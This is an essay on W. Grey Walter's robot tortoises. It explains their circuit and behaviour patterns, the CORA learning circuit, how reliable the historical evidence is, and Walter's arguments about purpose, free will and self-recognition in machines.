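# W. Grey Walter on purpose, free will and mind in machines

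## Who was Grey Walter, and how did his tortoises work?

William Grey Walter (1910–1977) was a British neurophysiologist who spent most of his career recording the electrical activity of the human brain. He came from Kansas City, where his British father worked on a newspaper, and studied physiology at Cambridge. In 1935 he joined the neurologist Frederick Golla at the Maudsley Hospital in London to try out the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of brain waves, on patients. Ray Cooper describes an early success in *Walter, (William) Grey (1910-1977)*: an abnormal EEG led to the discovery of a brain tumour in a patient whom doctors had thought schizophrenic. In 1939 Golla and Walter moved to Bristol to open the Burden Neurological Institute, where Walter directed the physiology department. He identified and named the delta and theta rhythms, worked on radar during the war, and published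 some 170 papers, nearly all of them on brain waves, before a road accident in 1970 ended his research. His robots were a sideline, which he built to test the idea that a brain's powers depend more on the connections between its cells than on their number. According to a 1949 newspaper report cited by the roboticist Owen Holland in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), he built them in a back room of his house with help from his wife Vivian, also an EEG researcher.

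The robots belong to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system's output returns to affect its input. For example, when a room falls below the set temperature, a thermostat switches the heating on, and the resulting warmth makes it switch the heating off again. This is negative feedback, because the returning signal works against the change that produced it, and the temperature settles near the chosen value. In positive feedback the returning signal adds to the change, so the output grows until it runs out of energy or meets some other limit. Walter's example was an explosion. Engineers found the concept new, but Walter pointed out in a later essay on cybernetics that physiologists already knew it as reflex action. He often called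 a system with feedback "reflexive".

### The parts and the circuit

The clearest account of the machine is a set of typed notes that Walter wrote around 1960 for someone who had just received one. Holland found the notes in the Burden archives and printed them in full.

Each tortoise had three wheels. The front wheel, which both drove and steered, was at the bottom of a vertical column. A photoelectric cell at the top of the column sat behind a mask that admitted light only from the front, so this "eye" always pointed the way the front wheel was heading. One motor drove the wheel, and another turned the whole column through full circles, always in the same direction, a motion Walter called scanning. The two rear wheels ran free. A shell hung over the machine on a rubber mount, and a knock from any side or a steep enough slope shifted the shell and closed a touch contact beneath it. Walter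 took gears for the first model from old clocks and gas meters.

Two miniature valves (vacuum tubes, which amplify a weak electrical signal) and two relays (switches worked by an electric current) connected the sensors to the motors. Each relay powered the driving motor when on and the steering motor when off. Relay 2 drew current directly from the battery, while relay 1 drew it through a small headlamp and could deliver only about half as much. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953), an appendix to his book *The Living Brain*, Walter explained how light controlled the relays. In the dark, the first valve passed its full current and held relay 1 on, while relay 2 stayed off. Light on the photocell reduced the first valve's current. Moderate light reduced it too little to switch relay 1 off, but the second valve amplified the reduction enough to switch relay 2 on. Bright light reduced the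 current so much that relay 1 switched off, while relay 2 stayed on.

The motor speeds follow from the relay positions, and so do the four behaviour patterns that Walter labelled E, P, N and O.

| Situation | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor | Headlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark (E, exploring) | on | off | half speed | full speed | lit |
| Moderate light (P, approach) | on | on | full speed | stopped | out |
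| Bright light (N, avoidance) | off | on | full speed | half speed | lit |
| Shell displaced (O, obstacle) | alternates | alternates | half and full by turns | full and half by turns | lit |

### The four patterns

In pattern E the tortoise creeps forward while its front wheel keeps turning, so it follows a looping path called a cycloid, like that of a point on a rolling wheel. In the dark it continues this way indefinitely, covering the floor.

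Pattern P begins when the eye sweeps across a moderate light. The steering motor stops with the front wheel at whatever angle it has reached, and the driving motor goes to full speed. Unless the light is straight ahead of the body, the fixed angle makes the machine curve, and the light gradually leaves the eye's field of view. Relay 2 then drops out and scanning starts again. Since the column turns only one way, it may need almost a whole rotation to find the light, which looks clumsy. But each time it finds the light again, the body points more nearly at the lamp, so the aiming error shrinks as the machine approaches. Walter classed this as negative feedback.

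A capacitor between the two valves makes the circuit respond more strongly to a change in light than to a steady glow. The faint light of a distant lamp therefore stops the scanning only for a moment, long enough for the tortoise to start toward it. On the next sweep the tortoise is a little nearer and the pause is a little longer. A second, direct connection between the valves carries strong signals without decay, so close to the lamp the pause lasts for as long as the eye stays on the light.

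The change from P to N depends on distance. A lamp's brightness at the tortoise's eye varies inversely with the square of its distance. In an example from Walter's notes, a lamp just bright enough to operate relay 2 at four feet is four times as bright at two feet, since (4/2)² = 4. At one foot it is sixteen times as bright. If, for illustration, relay 1 needed sixteen times as much light as relay 2, the tortoise would start toward this lamp at four feet and turn away at one. It turns away in a smooth curve because the steering motor comes back on at half speed while the driving motor is still at full speed. In Walter's words, it seeks "an optimum light, not a maximum".

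Pattern O takes over when the shell touches something. The contact connects the second valve's output, through a capacitor, to the first valve's input. Any signal at the input now passes through both valves and returns much larger, and this positive feedback turns the amplifier into an oscillator. The relays flip back and forth about once a second, switching the circuit between its settings for darkness and for bright light. Walter chose the timing so that the tortoise spent about a third of each cycle steering hard and pushing gently, and the rest pushing hard and steering gently. The tortoise has no reverse gear, but its front wheel keeps turning and eventually points backward. The machine butts, swivels and recoils until the shell hangs free, and one further oscillation helps to carry it clear.

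While the oscillation lasts, the tortoise cannot steer toward a light, however bright, because the relays follow the oscillation and the two valves cannot amplify the photocell's signal at the same time. In the notes Walter called the amplifiers "quite blind to outside information", which is a little too strong by his own earlier account. He had written in 1953 that light on the photocell shortened the cycle of pattern O, so the tortoise made its avoiding movements faster near a lamp than in the dark.

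### The hutch

Walter also wanted the tortoise to keep itself charged. The second machine's name, Elsie, stood for "electro-mechanical robot, light-sensitive with internal and external stability", and the internal stability was to come from a hutch with a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger inside. (Elmer, the first machine, was simply an "electro-mechanical robot".)

The scheme relied on the valves amplifying less as the battery ran down, so that it took a stronger light to set off pattern N. When the battery was fresh, the hutch lamp was bright enough to turn the tortoise away at the door, but when it was low, the lamp no longer triggered avoidance and pattern P brought the machine all the way in. There it met charging contacts on the floor, and the charger was meant to hold it still until the battery was full. Once released, the tortoise would again avoid the lamp and leave.

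Holland found no record of the full recharging cycle ever succeeding, although the BBC told newsreel viewers in 1950 that Elsie ran home to her hutch whenever her batteries began to fail. Photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but this establishes only that she could steer to the lamp. Walter conceded in *The Living Brain* that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside", out of power after failing to find light or struggling with an immovable obstacle. At some point the lamp set the original hutch on fire, and the replacement had a lamp but never a charger.

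### How good the record is

Walter published little technical detail about the tortoises. Most of it is in two short *Scientific American* articles, from 1950 and 1951, and in *The Living Brain*. Holland thinks it practically impossible to work out from these alone how the tortoise produced each piece of behaviour. Walter's son Nicolas recalled that his father found sustained writing difficult, and that Walter's own father wrote both of Walter's books, including *The Living Brain*, from notes and conversations. Margaret Boden, in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, counts this among the reasons scientists long dismissed the machines as toys. She gives more weight to the newspaper publicity, which put off even some of Walter's friends in the Ratio Club, a small dining club of British cyberneticians.

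The only known footage of Elmer and Elsie, a BBC item from 1950, is weaker evidence than it looks. Holland noticed that one tortoise's obstacle response was not working and that part of the film runs at double speed. In the last scene Elsie heads straight for her hutch, almost certainly because someone had disabled the steering.

Long-exposure photographs from about the same time are more useful. Walter fixed candles to the shells, so the photographs recorded each tortoise's path across the floor of his house as a trail of light. The University of the West of England reproduces some of the Burden material in *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, where the captions describe these pictures as the best scientific records of what the machines did. Patterns E and P are easy to pick out in them, but pattern N is harder. One picture shows Elsie circling a lamp at a distance. An exhibition text from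 the Institute presented this as a search for the optimum, but Holland points out that P interrupted by ordinary scanning could have produced the same track. The candles were also bright enough to attract a tortoise themselves, which makes any scene with two machines or a reflecting surface harder to interpret.

Elmer and Elsie were unreliable, and nobody saw them after 1951, but that year Walter's technician, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, built six better tortoises, at least two of which survive. In 1995 the University of the West of England team modelled two working replicas on one of the six, using many original parts and modern motors, and they are confident that the replicas reproduce the original behaviour. Thanks to this hardware, we can be about as sure as such things allow of how the circuit worked, but we are much less sure what Elmer and Elsie did on a given evening in 1950.

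### The tortoise of February 1948

The first two machines are usually dated to 1948–49. The University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises* gives those dates, but says the machines were built at the Institute, not at home. Newspapers were already describing a finished tortoise early in 1948. On 28 February, *American Brain Expert's Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities*, in the *Otago Daily Times*, reported that Walter had made one with microphones, colour vision and temperature instruments. According to the article, it moaned in the cold, came to heel at its master's voice, and purred at visitors in silk stockings. No surviving tortoise has any sensors beyond one light cell and one touch contact.

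The machine did not exist. The story came from the London *Daily Express* of 25 February. *M. speculatrix*, a collection of press cuttings on the robots, includes Walter's reply from the same day, in which he said that such a tortoise should be possible in theory and that he planned to make one if he had the time. The New Zealand papers printed the original claim anyway. In late May the Associated Press was still quoting him as saying "when I get the time to build it".

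*Letter from J.W. Ridgeway to William Grey Walter, 10 March 1948* does not fit this chronology, because in it Ridgeway asked Walter to bring the "female robot tortoise" to London. He also enclosed a memorandum on an agreement between Walter and Edison Swan, a firm that made instruments for the Institute. It seems likelier that Ridgeway had read the *Express*, or meant a model that Walter had promised, than that an early Elsie was already running, since Walter was still describing the tortoise as unbuilt eleven weeks later. The *Express* reported in December 1949 that Elmer was more than a year old, which would put the first working machine in the second half of 1948.

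In the Australian version of the February story, *This Toy Tortoise Begs and Sulks*, Walter also predicts, without giving a date, that eventually one could make a robot able to find its way about, "speak like a child, answer questions", and do sums. The several printings all seem to go back to the *Express*, so they count as a single source, and that source was wrong about the tortoise itself. Still, in his reply Walter withdrew only the claim to have built the machine. In his later essay he complained of myth-makers "reporting dragons where there are only electronic tortoises", but he had started some of the myths himself. In that May interview he was still promising a tortoise that would nestle against a visitor's leg, take fright at an exclamation, and come back from under the sofa at a low whistle.

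## Can a few connected elements produce complex behaviour?

Walter put the number of nerve cells in the human brain at about 10 billion (the modern estimate is about 86 billion). He saw no practical way to build a model with that many parts, because it would have been too big and expensive and would have used too much power. In *The Living Brain* he asked instead whether the brain's abilities might come less from the number of its units than from "the richness of their interconnexion". He could test this interconnection hypothesis cheaply, with a model of two or three elements. Holland quotes the passages in which Walter worked out what such a model might do.

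### Seven modes from two cells

Walter imagined a creature with two brain cells, A and B. Activity in A produces behaviour a, and activity in B produces behaviour b. He counted seven modes of behaviour for this creature.

| Mode | Inside the creature | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| O | neither cell active | none |
| A | only A active | a |
| B | only B active | b |
| A+B | both active, independently | a and b mixed |
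| A→B | A drives B | b, subordinate to A |
| A←B | B drives A | a, subordinate to B |
| A←→B | each drives the other | a and b by turns |

A single cell has only two modes, on and off. The tortoise used at least two of the modes in which one element drives another. Its first valve normally drove the second (A→B). When something displaced the shell, each valve drove the other (A←→B), which made the behaviour alternate.

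Walter wrote that an observer could identify the first four modes by watching, but could identify the last three only by operating on the system and "dissecting out the arrows". For example, if the creature shows behaviour b, a watcher cannot tell whether B is acting alone or A is driving B. To find out, the observer has to disconnect A and see whether b stops. Alternation is easy to see, but a hidden third component could be switching A and B on in turn.

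To an observer, A→B looks like B and A←B looks like A, so the seven modes have at most five different appearances. Even two cells therefore have more internal arrangements than visible behaviours, which is a good point about method but awkward for the hypothesis.

### The count for a thousand elements

Walter went on to calculate that 1,000 elements could be connected in about 10^300,000 ways. He thought this would provide enough responses for any conceivable individual, even if many millions of the arrangements proved "lethal or ineffective". Holland gives the figure without the working, but a simple reconstruction comes close to it. Each of the 1,000 elements can have a one-way link to each of the other 999, which makes 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible links. Each link is either present or absent, so the number of wirings is

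2^999,000 ≈ 10^300,700.

Presumably Walter rounded the exponent. The same approach also gives his smaller totals. Suppose that k of the n elements are active and that only links between active elements matter. There are C(n,k) ways to choose the active elements and 2^(k(k−1)) ways to link them, so the number of modes is

M(n) = Σ C(n,k) × 2^(k(k−1)), summed from k = 0 to n.

This gives 2 modes for one element, 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 for two, and 80 for three. For 1,000 elements the last term is far larger than all the others combined, and the total is again about 2^999,000. This reconstruction is not Walter's own, but it fits all his figures, so he probably counted roughly this way.

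The arithmetic is correct, but it counts possible circuits, and Walter wanted to count behaviours. Many circuits behave alike, and many more do nothing useful. Excluding a few million hardly changes such a large total, but the total doesn't show what share of the circuits would keep an animal alive. Evolution or learning would still have to find those circuits, and having more possibilities can make the search harder.

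A fixed circuit also has only one wiring. The astronomical total is the number of different machines one could make from the parts, not the number of things any one machine can do. An animal could use more of that total only by changing its connections. The tortoise did this in a very small way when its touch contact added a link between the valves.

The calculation also does not show that connections matter more than the number of elements, because the number of possible links grows roughly as the square of the number of elements. A thousand elements allow about a million links, while ten billion cells allow about 10^20.

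So the support for the hypothesis has to come from the hardware. Going by Walter's account of the circuit, if someone cut the connections between the two valves, relay 2 would never switch on. The tortoise would explore in moderate light exactly as it did in the dark, and in bright light it would stand still with its front wheel turning. It would no longer approach a lamp or work its way around a chair. Most of the interesting behaviour therefore depends on the connections, at least in a machine with two valves.

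### Tidying and crowding

In his 1963 essay on cybernetics, Walter admitted that the tortoises had surprised him: "If I had thought more clearly I might have foreseen these effects". One surprise was the dance in front of a mirror, and others came from putting several machines together. These are cases of emergence, in which interacting simple parts produce behaviour that nobody separately designed.

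The tidying that Walter described in his notes of about 1960 is perhaps the easiest example to follow. The tortoise could see a lamp over light, low obstacles scattered on the floor. As it approached the lamp, veered off and wandered about, it gradually cleared the obstacles away and sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall.

The four patterns are enough to explain this, although nothing in the circuit represents a box, a wall or a tidy room. Pattern P sends the tortoise toward the lamp until its shell hits a box. Pattern O then takes over, and the machine butts and turns until it is free, usually shifting the box a little, then heads for the lamp again. A box in the middle of the floor moves almost every time the tortoise hits it, but a box against the wall cannot move any further, so over time the boxes collect at the edges.

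Walter called pattern O "prepotent" over P and N, meaning it overrides them. He pointed out that O still helps P, because a tortoise that stops responding to the lamp while it clears an obstacle is more likely to reach the lamp.

The group behaviour depends on the headlamp, which is lit while a tortoise scans and goes out when the tortoise drives toward a moderate light. When two tortoises meet in the dark, each detects the other's lamp and starts toward it, which turns off its own lamp. Both have then lost their targets, so they go back to scanning, their lamps come on, and the approach can begin again. If they touch, pattern O separates them. Walter reported that with more machines, groups formed and dissolved in intricate patterns.

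He also confined them to a smaller space. Collisions became more frequent, and suddenly the whole group stopped responding to light and became, in his words, "inaccessible and aggressive". Pattern O accounts for most of this too. A tortoise cannot steer by light while something is pressing on its shell, or for about a second afterwards, so if the knocks come faster than that, it never recovers. The change may have been sudden because a tortoise in pattern O butts and swivels, which sets off pattern O in its neighbours.

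With more room, the machines could all respond to a shared light, and Walter wrote that this turned cooperation into competition. The competition can be explained without rivalry, since the machines were all driving to the same place and got in each other's way.

The evidence for the group effects is thin. Walter wrote that one could measure the "population pressure", but he gave no measurements and did not say how many machines he used. There is at least a photograph of two tortoises interacting. The Institute's exhibition text describes a stately minuet that became a ruthless struggle when the hutch light came on. Holland thinks this text belongs to a surviving picture of Elmer and Elsie. In that picture he sees a rather messy encounter, after which Elsie crosses Elmer's track and eventually heads for the hutch. He also suspects that the candles accounted for some of the attraction.

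### Counting the neurons

The description "two neurons" arguably leaves out most of the machine. The relays switch between on and off, and a capacitor makes the response to a faint light die away. The gearing turns the eye and the front wheel together, so the wheel is already pointing at a lamp when the eye detects it, and the steering direction doesn't have to be calculated. It is also unclear whether two valves should count as two elements, since elsewhere in the 1963 essay Walter gives a pair of valves as a typical *single* element of an artificial system.

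The tortoise's behaviour also depends partly on the room. Light grows stronger as the tortoise approaches a lamp, so the machine turns away at a certain distance without measuring distance. Some of the apparent complexity also comes from the observer's interpretation. The exhibition text presents one candle trail as an example of "discernment", saying that Elsie ignores a candle while she deals with an obstacle and briefly remembers the obstacle afterwards. Holland finds the trail consistent with this description but says that nobody could deduce the whole description from the picture.

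Walter attributed much of the creature's lifelike behaviour to its motors. He wrote that with two elements, an eye and a sensitive skin, it was still "no more lifelike than a telephone or a pithed frog" (a frog with its brain destroyed). It began to behave like a single-celled animal when he added the two motors.

A defender of Walter can accept all of this and call it the lesson of the tortoises. In a dark, empty room the machine only traces loops. Adding a lamp, some boxes or a second tortoise produces new behaviour without any new components, so it was a mistake to look for all the complexity inside the animal.

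This seems right as an account of behaviour, but it changes the hypothesis. Walter set out to show the importance of connections between brain cells, whereas the tortoises show the importance of connections among cells, body and surroundings. They are good evidence that an observer can easily overestimate the machinery behind behaviour, but much weaker evidence about why a human brain needs billions of cells, because nobody would have thought that anything the tortoises did required so many.

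### A machine that learns

Before building anything, Walter listed thirteen attributes that a lifelike model should have in some measure. The tortoises had some claim to seven: exploration, curiosity, goal-seeking, self-regulation, the avoidance of dilemmas, unpredictability (which he equated with free will) and the beginnings of social behaviour. Holland points out that the other six (learning, memory, forgetting, foresight, association of ideas and recognition of forms) came from a separate learning circuit.

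The basic tortoise could have none of these six because it retained almost nothing from its past. Its behaviour depended on current light and contact, the battery and whatever charge remained on a few capacitors, so it would hit the same stool again even after a hundred collisions.

Walter called the learning circuit CORA, for Conditioned Reflex Analogue, and a tortoise equipped with it *Machina docilis*, the teachable machine. He presented it to the public in *A Machine that Learns* (Scientific American, 1951). He modelled the circuit on the work of the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a bell that regularly came before food.

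CORA used a whistle in place of the bell and a flash of light, which already made a tortoise approach, in place of the food. At first the whistle had no effect. If a flash repeatedly followed it within a short time, the circuit registered the coincidences. Once these were significant enough to pass a set threshold, they started an electrical oscillation in a resonant circuit. This oscillation served as the memory, and while it lasted, the whistle alone could make the tortoise approach. Without further pairings the oscillation slowly died away, and the association was lost. Boden explains that the same circuit could learn avoidance if the whistle regularly came just before the tortoise hit something.

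Walter recalled teaching a moving model by blowing a police whistle and kicking the model, about a dozen times. When he then removed a stool from its path and blew the whistle, the machine dodged as if the stool were still there. In a more ambitious experiment, one of the whistle's two notes meant food and the other an obstacle. When he sounded both, the machine went to a dark part of the room and circled there for five minutes, which he compared to a neurosis. Rest was enough to end it, and the machine eventually found its way home, but Walter considered surgery (removing the circuit) the most satisfactory treatment.

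It is unclear how far Walter developed this moving model. Boden says that CORA was a static box on a workbench, which Walter connected to a tortoise's circuitry but never built into one. The surviving box, which the Science Museum Group dates to about 1953, fits that description. However, the reporter Chapman Pincher described a mobile "Cora" at a conference in Paris in January 1951, and wrote that it responded to the whistle alone after twenty pairings with a torch. Walter's own account of the stool also requires a machine that moved. Walter most likely built a short-lived mobile version first and then the box.

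CORA's threshold reflects Walter's view that learning is statistical. A flash that follows a whistle once may be a coincidence, and an animal that learned from every coincidence would soon acquire many useless habits, so it has to wait until enough evidence accumulates. Walter regarded logical deduction as the special case in which confidence in the data and the rules is extremely high. Suppose a light follows a whistle 90% of the time, and food follows the light 90% of the time whether or not there was a whistle. The whistle then predicts food by this route with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If both figures rise to 100%, the prediction becomes certain and has the form of a deduction: whistle, therefore light, therefore food.

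This is a plausible idea about how a brain might come to reason, but CORA could not test it because the machine learned single associations and did not chain them together. A theory of confidence also does not by itself explain what "follows from" means, since a conclusion can follow from premises that nobody has much confidence in.

Form recognition was on the list because CORA could respond to part of a familiar combination as if the whole were present. Walter considered this "essentially the same process" as recognising a pattern. Boden notes that neural network researchers celebrated a similar ability thirty years later, though recognising a face from a glimpse requires much more than associating one whistle with one light.

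Walter also thought he had found something like CORA's memory in the brain. In EEG recordings, an oscillation followed the response to a visual stimulus only when the stimulus had become significant, for example because it regularly signalled that the subject had to act. He called the resemblance "quite startling". It gave him a reason to investigate these rhythms, but their appearance under these conditions does not show that they stored anything.

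### From toys to forerunners

For nearly thirty years most scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys. Boden's explanations include the newspaper publicity, Walter's sketchy technical accounts, and electronics too primitive for anyone to take the ideas much further. One exception was the French cyberneticist Pierre de Latil, who called the machines revolutionary in 1953. The public had already seen light-following gadgets. At a Paris radio exhibition in 1929, a robot dog called Philidog followed a torch and barked when the torch came too close to its nose. A visitor could hardly tell from the outside that Walter's machine was a model of a nervous system. CORA had more to offer scientists but made even less impression, partly because it was a box on a bench and dull to watch.

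The tortoises also performed unreliably. The computing pioneer Alan Turing and some friends saw two of them during the 1951 Festival of Britain, and the Science Museum's *tortoises and turing* records that they found the machines amusing but rather unresponsive that day. Turing's friend Robin Gandy joked that one had general paralysis of the insane.

Opinion shifted in the late 1980s, when roboticists began building machines that worked by simple reactions to their surroundings, without a central plan. Holland calls the tortoises the first behaviour-based robots and the first use of emergence in robotics, and says they were still "in the vanguard" of the field in 2003. *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, a picture caption from Carnegie Mellon University, makes a more modest assessment, likening their simple reactions to bacterial "intelligence". Walter would have had little reason to object, since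 he had compared the tortoise to a protozoan.

Boden considers Walter's analysis of prepotent patterns equivalent to the "subsumption architecture" that the roboticist Rodney Brooks published in 1986. A robot with this architecture has several layers of control, each running from sensors to motors, and some layers can override others. Walter probably had some direct influence on Brooks, since *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* reports that Brooks drew on Walter's work.

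Brooks's and Walter's designs produce similar behaviour in different ways. In Brooks's, the designer decides which layer overrides which, and can add a new layer while leaving the old ones in place. In Walter's tortoise, touch overrides light because the same two valves handle both and cannot amplify and oscillate at once. Walter would have had to redesign the circuit to reverse that priority or add a fifth behaviour pattern.

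## Can a machine have a purpose, free will or a sense of itself?

In the 1963 essay, Walter complained that verbal disputes about behaviour usually end with "it depends on what you mean by", and he thought a working model could do better. He called such models "crystallised hypotheses" because every part has a definite job and a wrong idea clearly fails when someone builds it, whereas an idea expressed only in words can be reinterpreted. He used the tortoises to apply this method to purpose, free will and self-recognition.

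### Purpose

Walter wrote that after Darwin, biologists became afraid to ask in public what an organ was for, although they still thought about purposes in private. They feared teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, which seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Walter thought feedback made the question respectable again. By his definition, one can legitimately ask about a system's purpose if it has a reflexive component. Answering requires knowing which quantity the feedback keeps within limits and what would happen if it stopped doing so.

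His example was a lavatory cistern. A plain tank under a running tap fills and overflows. The cause is obvious, but nothing about the tank shows what it is for. A cistern adds a ball-cock, a float on an arm that closes the inlet valve as the water rises. If the ball-cock fails, the tank stays empty or overflows, so the ball-cock seems to control the water level. But the level also controls the ball-cock. Walter conceded that the water might flow in order to adjust the height of the float, and that only evidence about the design could settle the matter.

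The ancient engineer Ktesibios built a water clock that needed a constant water level so that water would flow out at a steady rate. According to *The Things We Do*, he kept the level constant in much the same way as a modern toilet does. The same kind of feedback loop therefore helps measure time in one device and prepare for the next flush in the other. We can tell from the loop which quantity a system holds steady, but in these cases the reason for holding it steady comes from the people who wanted a clock or a toilet.

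By this test the tortoise's own purpose is modest. Its feedback steers it towards a light and keeps it away from the brightest part. It would do the same with a candle or a reflection, so "going home to feed" describes Walter's purpose in putting a lamp in the hutch.

Walter's bolder conclusion from the cistern was that in a reflexive system "causality disappears as purpose emerges". The water level moves the float, the float moves the valve, and the valve changes the level, so he thought there was no longer a single direction from cause to effect.

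The arrow comes back if we date each step. Suppose the cistern should hold 20 cm of water, and that each second the valve admits enough to close half the remaining gap. If h(t) is the level after t seconds, then

h(t+1) = h(t) + ½ × (20 − h(t)).

The tank starts empty, and the water level reaches 10 cm after one second, 15 cm after two and 17.5 cm after three. Each level sets the valve opening that produces the next level. No level causes itself, and the full tank at the end does not cause the valve to open at the start. The puzzle arises only if we leave out the times and ask whether the level controls the valve or the valve controls the level.

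Walter's claim has a more defensible version. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Henry Yin argues that linear causation, on which most behavioural research relies, does not apply to any control system with negative feedback. A leaking cistern shows why someone might think this. If the ball-cock works well, the valve opens wider to match the leak while the water level hardly changes. An investigator might then find almost no correlation between valve and level, even though the level moves the float. Good control can make causes hard to detect in this sort of study, which is a problem for experimenters, but the causes still exist.

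Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had been more careful twenty years earlier in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor. It called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. It reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the remaining error guides the next movement. A target-seeking torpedo fits this description, but a clock does not, because its movement heads toward no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. In this scheme the tortoise would be teleological but not predictive. It would be like an amoeba following a stimulus, and unlike a cat, which runs to where the mouse will be.

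They described purposefulness as "quite independent of causality" and said that teleological systems could be deterministic. So they set causality aside, whereas Walter said it disappeared. They also judged purpose by an object's inputs and outputs, and deliberately ignored its structure. Walter's test requires some knowledge of what regulates what. His rule seems better here, because he showed that a two-cell creature can have different internal arrangements and look the same.

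The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the 1943 definitions covered far too much. If behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. A torpedo on the end of a ship's towing wire would correct its course until it hit the ship, but it isn't seeking the ship in any interesting sense. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without implicitly relying on human purposes, since an observer could choose as the goal whatever state the process happened to end in.

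Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They dismissed some of his points as merely verbal. Their best example, which *The Things We Do* quotes, is a car chasing a man. They thought we should analyse the car's behaviour in essentially the same way whether a human driver or a mechanism was steering it.

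The towed torpedo is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Its energy comes from the ship, so its behaviour is passive under the 1943 scheme, which counts only active behaviour as purposeful. Walter's definition does not require behaviour to be active, so it may cover even a marble in a bowl. When someone pushes the marble off centre, its displacement produces the force that returns it.

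The car is a harder case for Taylor, though it may be persuasive partly because we know what a murderous driver wants. In a second paper he gave his own account, which relied on belief and desire in a broad sense. For instance, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. It is hard to find anything in two valves that would count as a belief even in this sense.

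The philosopher Hans Jonas published a critique of cybernetics in the early 1950s. He thought that when a human pilot steers a torpedo, the purpose belongs to the pilot, and that replacing the pilot with a regulator gives neither the regulator nor the torpedo a purpose of its own. In his view, animals act because they need things or care about them, whereas a feedback loop has no needs.

The tortoise is a better test of this argument than a torpedo, because Walter meant it to look after itself. It was supposed to enter the hutch only when its battery was low, which is at least something like hunger. But a flat battery did the tortoise little harm. Someone could recharge it a month later and it would carry on, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies and decays. So Jonas seems right about this machine. It is less clear that he is right about all machines, since one that had to keep rebuilding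 itself to survive might have needs. He would probably not have accepted even that machine's behaviour as evidence of needs, because he held that only life can recognise life. This protects his view from counterexamples but also makes it very hard to test.

### Free will

Walter used "free will" in two senses. In the list of lifelike attributes in *The Living Brain*, it meant unpredictability. In the 1963 essay, it meant a free choice between two equal alternatives, which he believed medieval scholastic philosophers required as evidence of free will.

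Unpredictability is easy to achieve, but few people would want a free will that consisted of nothing more. A tortoise's path depends on where its eye was pointing at the start, the state of its battery and the grip of its wheels, and small differences grow with every collision. An onlooker cannot measure all of this, and so cannot predict where the machine will be in five minutes. The same is true of a roulette wheel, which Rosenblueth and colleagues gave as their example of a device built for purposelessness.

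The second sense comes from Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. According to Walter, a tortoise facing two equal lights went to one first, instead of crawling between them or jittering on the spot as one might expect of a machine. If that light became too bright at close quarters, it then moved off toward the other.

The tortoise can choose between two equally distant lamps because its scanning eye sees them one at a time. Suppose the eye turns 60 degrees per second and lamps A and B are 60 degrees apart as seen from the tortoise. After sweeping across A, the eye would reach B one second later, but the sight of A stops the scanning and sends the tortoise forward first. Once the tortoise has moved, the lamps will usually no longer be equally far away. Walter added that the tortoise does not always go to the first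 lamp it sights, because the result also depends on the angle between the eye and the body.

The tie-break is biased towards A, although the lamps are identical. The eye turns only one way, so it meets B first only if it starts in the 60 degrees between A and B. From the other 300 degrees it meets A first. With a random starting angle, the odds are 5 to 1 that it meets A first.

Walter wrote that "on the scale of time there can be no symmetry", which is too strong, because two signals can arrive together. A machine with a separate eye for each lamp could get stuck just as the ass does. The tortoise escapes because it scans with a single eye that has a narrow view. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that scanning seldom or never occurs in organisms, and pointed out that a human eye has millions of receptors working side by side. So scanning is one way out of the dilemma, but a real donkey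 probably wouldn't use it.

The tortoise's behaviour is still determined. If it started again with its eye at the same angle and everything else unchanged, it would go to the same lamp. Walter accepted this in the notes that Holland printed, calling the system "deterministic mechanically" and writing that it "seems to be able to choose". He concluded that this sort of choice needs no mysterious power, "only an ability to change a point of view".

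The tortoise's choice between two identical lamps shows that a deterministic machine need not freeze between equal options, but it is a poor account of free will on either of the usual views. Breaking a tie doesn't require free will, since tossing a coin would also save Buridan's ass. If freedom requires that more than one future be open, the tortoise doesn't have it. Compatibilists think that a determined choice can still be free, typically if it comes from the chooser's own reasons, but the tortoise has no reasons to weigh, and two identical lamps would not give it any.

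The photographic evidence is also incomplete. One of the candle-trail pictures shows Elsie starting midway between two candles and breaking the tie. Holland can explain the first part of the trail, in which she heads for the left candle with recognisable stretches of patterns P and E. She then makes a long, slightly curved run to the other candle, but he can find no light in the right position to keep her going for the last half of it. According to the Institute's exhibition text, the tortoise circles between the two lights until something else attracts it "or it perishes for want of nourishment", so it might have starved as the ass did.

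### Self-recognition

Walter added the headlamp to help him find faults, because the scanner sometimes jammed and he could not easily tell a jam from a response to light. One evening a tortoise wandered into the hall of his house, where a mirror was leaning against the wall. The people in the house heard a high squeaking, thought the machine must be "seriously unwell", and ran out and found it dancing in front of the mirror.

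A feedback loop through the mirror explains this behavior. The headlamp is on while the tortoise scans. When the eye detects the lamp's reflection, the tortoise stops scanning and the lamp goes out. With no light in view, the tortoise starts scanning again and the lamp comes back on, so the cycle can repeat. An old-fashioned electric doorbell works on the same principle, since the moving hammer breaks the circuit that moves it.

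Walter called this positive feedback, although each change causes its own reversal, as in negative feedback. His choice of term is partly excusable, because Rosenblueth and colleagues had explained that poorly damped negative feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies and makes a machine oscillate.

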